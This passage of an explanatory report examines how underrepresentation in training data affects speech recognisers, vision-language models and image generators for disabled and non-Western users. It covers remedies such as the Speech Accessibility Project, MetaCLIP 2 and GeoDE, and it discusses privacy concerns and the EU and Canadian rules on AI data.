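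The best-known comparison between groups, *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), is now dated. Koenecke and colleagues ran interviews with 73 Black and 42 White Americans through systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, so vocabulary and grammar could not explain it. The systems had trouble with the sound of the speech, which suggests that the training data had too few recordings of Black speakers rather than too little text.

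A speech recognizer with a low error rate can still invent text. Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, learned from 680,000 hours of audio from the internet and writes its transcript token by token, as a language model does. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and another team tested it on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Whisper invented whole phrases or sentences in 1.7% of the segments from people with aphasia and in 1.2% of the others. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful, for example because they added violence that nobody had mentioned.

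Whisper invented text more often when speakers paused for longer, as people with aphasia often do. During a pause there is no speech to transcribe, so the model can add the words that usually come next, much as an image-description model does with a blurred photograph. The difference between the groups is modest, and the version of Whisper tested dates from 2023.

### Training on atypical speech

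Researchers have trained speech recognisers on more recordings of people with speech disabilities to see whether the systems would then recognise their speech better. The Speech Accessibility Project, which the University of Illinois runs with money from Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, pays people with speech disabilities to record themselves and has every recording transcribed by hand. Nobody ran the equivalent test on CLIP, which would be to retrain it with more captions that name white canes and see whether it then recognises them.

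*Community-Supported Shared Infrastructure in Support of Speech Accessibility* (Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues, 2024) describes a speech collection whose first release held recordings of 211 people whose speech was affected by Parkinson's disease. A standard recogniser had a word error rate of 3.4% for typical speakers and 36.3% for 42 other people with Parkinson's. After more training on the new recordings, the rate for those 42 fell to 23.7%. This reduced the gap by more than a third, from 32.9 percentage points to 20.3.

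The test speakers were not in the training data, so the recogniser had learned something about this kind of speech and not just about particular voices. If the typical speakers read easier texts, some of the original gap came from the texts, but that would not explain the drop from 36.3% to 23.7%. Few other results link missing data to a tool's failures so directly. Even so, training on a few hundred speakers was not enough to close the gap.

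By 2025 the project had over 400 hours of speech from more than 500 people with various conditions, and it invited other teams to compete at transcribing it. The best of the 22 teams reached a word error rate of 8.11%. This result can't be compared directly with the earlier study's, because the test speakers differed from the earlier 42 and the teams improved their models as well as their data. Only 12 of the 22 teams beat an ordinary version of Whisper, although all had access to the new recordings, so having the right data was evidently not enough without a good way to use it.

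All of these recordings are in American English, so they will help a Khmer speaker with Parkinson's only if what a recogniser learns from one language carries over to another.

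## Collecting more representative data, its costs and its rules

The Speech Accessibility Project reduced a speech recogniser's errors by paying for recordings from people whom earlier collections had mostly left out. Developers of vision-language models can likewise pay for pictures from underrepresented people, or they can change how they select pictures already on the web, which costs far less per picture.

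### Worldwide curation

Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MetaCLIP 2*, trained CLIP models from scratch on captioned web images without dropping any language. They did not use an older CLIP model as a filter. Instead, they compared each caption with a list of words and phrases in its own language, taken mainly from Wikipedia. They dropped captions that matched nothing on the list and thinned out those that matched only common entries. The chance of keeping a caption because of a given entry is

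$$p = \min\left(1, \frac{t}{n}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of captions that match the entry and $t$ is a threshold. Meta used a threshold of 170,000 for an earlier English collection. At that level, a caption whose only match is a word found in 17 million captions has a 1% chance of staying. If it also contains "white cane", and fewer than 170,000 captions do, it is certain to stay. A CLIP-score filter might discard the same picture.

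Chuang and colleagues set a separate threshold for each language so that rare entries supplied the same share of matches in each, about 6%. A single threshold of 170,000 would remove no captions from a language whose most common entry matches only 100,000. For a language with a million matches, the program adds up the counts, starting with the rarest entry, until the total reaches 60,000. The count of the last entry added becomes the threshold.

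This protects rare things that somebody has photographed and named, but it can't supply captions that nobody wrote. It also depends on Wikipedia, so it doesn't protect local names that are missing there.

According to a conference presentation of *MetaCLIP 2*, the collection contains five billion pairs, about two billion of them in English. The table compares three models of the same large design. Counting repeats, the first two processed 13 billion pairs each, and the third processed 29 billion so that it got as much English data as the English-only model.

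| Test | English only | Worldwide, equal training | Worldwide, more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 52.8% | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Household objects (Dollar Street) | 37.2% | 37.2% | 37.9% |
| Household and street objects (GeoDE) | 93.4% | 94.3% | 93.4% |
| ImageNet | 80.4% | 79.5% | 81.3% |

With equal training, the worldwide data raised accuracy on landmarks by 13 points but did not improve it on Dollar Street's household objects. Chuang and colleagues report that the change of data significantly improved results on tests of cultural diversity, but of these three object tests, only the landmark test supports that. The difference may arise because people post photos of landmarks with their names but rarely post captioned photos of household objects such as soap dishes. Dollar Street's unusual labels may also hide some progress, and its overall average doesn't show whether accuracy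 improved for poorer homes.

Keeping all languages also slightly lowered accuracy on ImageNet when the amount of training was equal, and accuracy recovered only when the team more than doubled the training. Even then, the next smaller model stayed 0.7 points below its English-only version. Developers who need a small model that runs on a phone may therefore still have to choose between better performance in English and support for other languages.

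### Paying people to take photographs

Developers have to ask people for pictures that nobody has put online. For *GeoDE*, Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) hired more than 4,500 people through the company Appen to photograph 40 kinds of object, including stoves, spices and road signs. They received 61,940 images, spread roughly evenly over six world regions. Each image cost $1.08, or about $67,000 in total, including quality checks but not the researchers' time.

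When researchers commission pictures, their instructions shape the collection. Workers had to photograph one object at a time, in good light and without blur, with nothing in front of it. Those rules exclude many of the pictures that blind people take. Pictures of stoves were scarce until the team defined a stove as any electric, gas or induction cooking surface, a definition that doesn't mention wood or charcoal. The regional sets are also less varied than their names suggest, since most of the African pictures came from Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa.

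To measure the benefit, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained the last layer of a recogniser on 38,353 ImageNet pictures, then replaced 29,820 of these with GeoDE pictures and trained it again. Accuracy on other GeoDE pictures rose from 66.9% to 87.8%, and the accuracy gap between Europe and Africa shrank from 7.2 points to 3.3. The recogniser may partly have learned GeoDE's style of photograph, so Dollar Street is a better test. Accuracy there rose from 60% to 69% on 13 shared kinds of object.

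The gain on Dollar Street was uneven. Accuracy rose from 36% to 63% for light fixtures, but fell from 76% to 68% for dustbins and from 89% to 85% for stoves. The published averages seem to give more weight to objects with more pictures. When all 13 kinds of object are weighted equally, average accuracy rose from about 67% to 74%.

Another of their experiments suggests that training pictures are much more useful when they resemble the pictures a model will be used on. Training on 250 Dollar Street pictures was as useful for recognising objects in Dollar Street pictures as training on 3,000 from GeoDE. For GeoDE pictures, 250 from GeoDE were more useful than all 4,788 Dollar Street pictures of the shared objects. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that a GeoDE picture is more useful, but each collection was also at least 12 times as useful per picture as the other for recognising objects in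 its own kind of picture. If the same is true of photographs taken by blind people, a few thousand of them could improve a description app more than a much larger number of tidy ones.

Commissioned pictures cannot replace pictures collected from the web, because a collection as large as LAION-400M would cost about $447 million at GeoDE's price per picture. Commissioning pictures to fill a known gap is much cheaper. In the earlier hypothetical example, a rare object needed 150,000 more pictures to catch up with a common one, which would cost $162,000.

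### Regional collections

Local contributors can supply names as well as pictures. An Ethiopian photographer will call injera by its name, where an outsider might write "flatbread". Open Images Extended, a large regional collection, has 478,000 images gathered through a game-like app. More than 80% of them come from India, according to Ramaswamy and colleagues, who describe the collection's size and coverage but report no improvement in a model. Tonja and colleagues used their African pictures only to test finished models, so their work doesn't show how much training on the pictures would improve a model.

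Choosing varied pictures from the web works less well than collecting new ones. GeoYFCC, a selection from Flickr, covers 62 countries, but most of those are in Europe.

### Data from disabled people

Be My Eyes users send whatever they need help with, in whatever light they have, so its data includes the kinds of images that GeoDE's instructions screened out. In November 2024, Be My Eyes and Microsoft announced that Be My Eyes would supply videos for training Microsoft's models. The videos show the objects, lighting and framing of blind people's daily lives. Be My Eyes said that it would first remove personal information from the files' metadata and that users could opt out. The announcement didn't include the number of videos or a measured improvement in any model.

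Fine-tuning on Braille and training on atypical speech both worked, which is good reason to expect a gain here too. But in those cases researchers tested the model before and after adding the data. Microsoft could make a similar comparison by training one copy of a model with the videos and one without, then testing both on pictures from blind people who had contributed no data.

Another project concerns how disabled people look in generated pictures. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models*, asked two image generators, Stable Diffusion XL and DALL-E 3, for photos of "a person with a disability". They also asked for photos of a person with mobility impairment, a blind person and a deaf person. Each generator made 100 pictures per request in July 2025, or 800 in all. The researchers then used CLIP to measure how closely the general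 pictures resembled each specific group:

$$\Delta_c = \text{sim}(\text{general}, c) - \text{mean}_{c' \neq c}\,\text{sim}(\text{general}, c')$$

Here $c$ is one of the three specific groups, $c'$ stands for the other two, and sim is the cosine similarity. Suppose a general picture has a similarity of 0.80 with the mobility pictures, 0.70 with those of blind people and 0.66 with those of deaf people. For mobility, $\Delta$ is 0.80 − 0.68, or 0.12, so the picture leans towards mobility impairment.

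Both generators showed this tendency, Stable Diffusion XL more strongly. CLIP measures it imperfectly because it also responds to backgrounds and colours and recognises many assistive objects poorly. But the result is consistent with earlier studies that Tian and colleagues review, which found that generators disproportionately drew disabled people as wheelchair users and as old or sad, and sometimes made the assistive device more visible than the person.

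OpenAI built more safeguards into DALL-E 3 than Stable Diffusion's developers built into their model, but DALL-E 3's portrayals were not clearly kinder. In a second test, on mental disorders, software rated Stable Diffusion XL's pictures as more negative, while human judges rated DALL-E 3's as more negative. DALL-E 3 drew more detailed scenes, which can convey more emotion and more stereotypes.

Ottobock, a maker of prostheses, has started a project with Microsoft and Hugging Face to make such pictures more accurate by working with disabled people (Bowler, *Working To Solve AI’s Disability Bias*, 2026). The project became public in September 2026, and no one is yet known to have measured whether it improves a model. It is aimed at image generators, so any benefit to blind people would be indirect. Well-captioned photographs of people using prostheses could also help train a model that describes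 images, but someone would have to test that separately.

### When a representative average still fails someone

In *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (2018), Shari Trewin, then an accessibility researcher at IBM, argued that the usual remedies are less effective for disability than for gender or race, because disabilities are extremely varied and people adapt to them in their own ways. A developer can add pictures of women until they make up half of a collection, but a collection that meets a target for "disabled people" may still leave out a man who is deaf, has a tremor and signs with one hand.

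Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre in Toronto, has described testing models meant to guide self-driving vehicles on a friend who moves her wheelchair backwards by pushing with her feet. In simulation, the vehicles kept going and hit her. After the developers trained the models on more pictures of wheelchair users, the result was the same, but the models' confidence was higher. Treviranus thinks the models had learned from the added data how wheelchairs usually move. This is one anecdote about an early system, but her explanation is plausible, because training on a pattern that holds for nearly all wheelchair users makes a model more confident, even in cases that don't fit the pattern.

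An average can hide the fact that a tool has become worse for some users. Suppose that, after more training, a speech recogniser's error rate falls from 20% to 10% for 95 users and rises from 60% to 80% for the other five. The average error rate falls from 22% to 13.5%, although the tool has become almost useless for those five. Measuring worst-group accuracy would reveal the problem only if the five belonged to one of the groups being measured.

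Group data can still help people who didn't contribute to it, as the Parkinson's recordings did. The objection applies more to relying on averages than to collecting data. A developer could publish the spread of results across individual users, including the worst results, at little extra cost per test. The developer would also have to deliberately recruit people with unusual needs. If one person in 10,000 uses a certain device, a random sample of 10,000 people will often include none of its users.

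### Privacy and what contributors get back

Recruiting such people makes the privacy problem worse, because the rarer a disability is, the more easily it identifies someone. A town of 20,000 would have about two users of that device, so a picture of it with the town's name almost reveals the device's owner. Trewin also pointed out that many people keep a disability to themselves because disclosing it can lead to discrimination.

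A photo can still show names and locations after they are removed from its metadata. A letter on the table may show both, and a blind photographer may not know that it is in the frame. GeoDE largely avoided this problem by requesting photos of single objects, and only 0.78% of the images its workers submitted contained identifying information. Researchers could partly make up for the private papers missing from VizWiz by having blind people photograph stand-ins, such as invented letters and empty medicine packets, in their own homes.

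An opt-out system collects data from everyone who doesn't object, including people who never saw the notice or found the setting inaccessible. Asking users to approve each video would give them more control but yield fewer videos, probably from an unrepresentative group of enthusiasts. Some people would presumably agree if they knew exactly who would receive their pictures, but the American Foundation for the Blind's survey suggests that few would want a technology company to have their sensitive papers.

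Contributors may also get little in return. A company can use their videos to improve a model, then sell it in a language or at a price that excludes many of them. GeoDE's workers were paid, but the $1.08 per picture also had to cover Appen's checks, and the researchers own the copyright. The people whose captions went into MetaCLIP 2 received nothing, and most can't know that their captions were used.

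Paying contributors and publishing the data answer different parts of this objection. Ramaswamy and colleagues released GeoDE in full, so a small company or a disability organisation can use it just as Meta can. But publishing videos of disabled people's homes is much riskier, because nobody can withdraw a file that others have copied. Contributors of such videos might gain more if the developer promised to report whether their data improved the tool for people like them.

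### Adapting a tool to one person

If no collection can represent everyone, a tool could learn from the person using it. CLIP learned well from example pictures of people's own belongings, and Gaines and Vertanen hope to have tools learn from each AAC user's writing in the same way. Such data can in principle stay on the user's device, which avoids much of the privacy problem.

But the user has to supply the data, often before getting any benefit. Someone who types five words a minute will take months to produce much text for a device to learn from, and nobody can give examples of an object they haven't come across yet.

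Personal adaptation also depends on the data the general model was first trained on. In cluttered scenes, example pictures helped CLIP more when it had been trained on more data, so better general data and personal examples work best together. A developer with a limited budget could spend it on data for common needs that the model handles badly, and make it easy for users to add their own examples for the rest.

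### European rules on data

The European Union's AI Act sets data requirements only for systems it classes as high-risk. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page says that data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. Developers must look for and act against biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also identify gaps in the data and consider where and by whom the system will be used. The article gives no figure for how representative the data must be, but a developer could hardly defend a high-risk tool for blind people in Greece if its data consisted of English captions and photographs by sighted people.

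These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and on 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk because they belong to certain regulated products. A system already on sale by the relevant date generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly.

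The same regulation changed the rules on sensitive data. To check whether an app works worse for people with a particular disability, a developer needs to know who has it, but European law restricts the use of health data. An exception for finding and correcting bias previously covered only developers of high-risk systems. A new Article 4a, in force since July 2026, extends the exception to other systems and models and to the organisations that use them.

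*Article 4a*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows a developer to use such data only where strictly necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. The developer must secure the data, record why it was needed, keep it from other parties and delete it once the bias is corrected. European data-protection bodies urged in January 2026 that the "strictly necessary" test remain, the National Law Review reported, and the final law kept it.

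The developer can't pass the data on, so the exception suits testing a model but not building a shared collection. A public dataset like ORBIT would need another legal basis, such as the explicit consent of the people in it. For systems that are not high-risk, Article 4a permits but does not require a search for bias.

Most ordinary assistive apps probably fall outside Article 10. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring and education, but not describing photographs, predicting words or captioning speech in general. The list also covers emotion recognition and some sorting of people by biometric data, so features that judge people could bring an app under the article. An app might therefore count as high-risk if it tells a blind user that a stranger looks angry, but not if it only reports that the stranger is wearing a red coat.

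A system can also be high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product requires assessment by an outside body, as a medical device might. The 2026 amendments exclude AI used only for non-safety aspects of "user assistance", but they count AI as a safety component if its failure would endanger health or safety. Misreading a medicine packet could endanger someone's health, but a general-purpose phone app is not normally a regulated product of this kind. A speech device or navigation aid sold as a medical device might be covered if it needs outside assessment.

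### Canada's accessibility standard

Canada has a voluntary standard on AI and disability, Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (CAN-ASC-6.2:2025). Treviranus chaired the committee that developed it. The agency's policy is that disabled people make up at least 30% of the experts on such committees. The standard is free to use and, according to OCAD University, was released on 3 December 2025.

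The standard's approach reflects the objection about averages. According to a passage reproduced by the Inclusive Design Research Centre, technical precision would not address the diversity of disabled people's requirements, so the standard concentrates on processes and intended outcomes, with more precise technical guidance to follow. This makes the standard adaptable, but it is harder for an outsider to check whether a company has complied. The goals in Accessibility Standards Canada's *Summary of standard CAN-ASC-6.2:2025* include equitable benefits for disabled people and "the choice not to use AI". A description app could offer that choice by keeping sighted volunteers available, as Be My Eyes does.

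The standard is broad enough to guide the makers of ordinary assistive apps, while the European data rules are mostly too narrow to do so. But no authority in Canada can enforce it, as Baker Botts' *Canada Releases Accessibility Standard for Artificial Intelligence* points out. The agency can recommend it to the minister responsible for the Accessible Canada Act, which could lead to binding rules for federally regulated organisations. Until then, an app maker has to follow it only if a law, a certification scheme or a customer's contract requires it.
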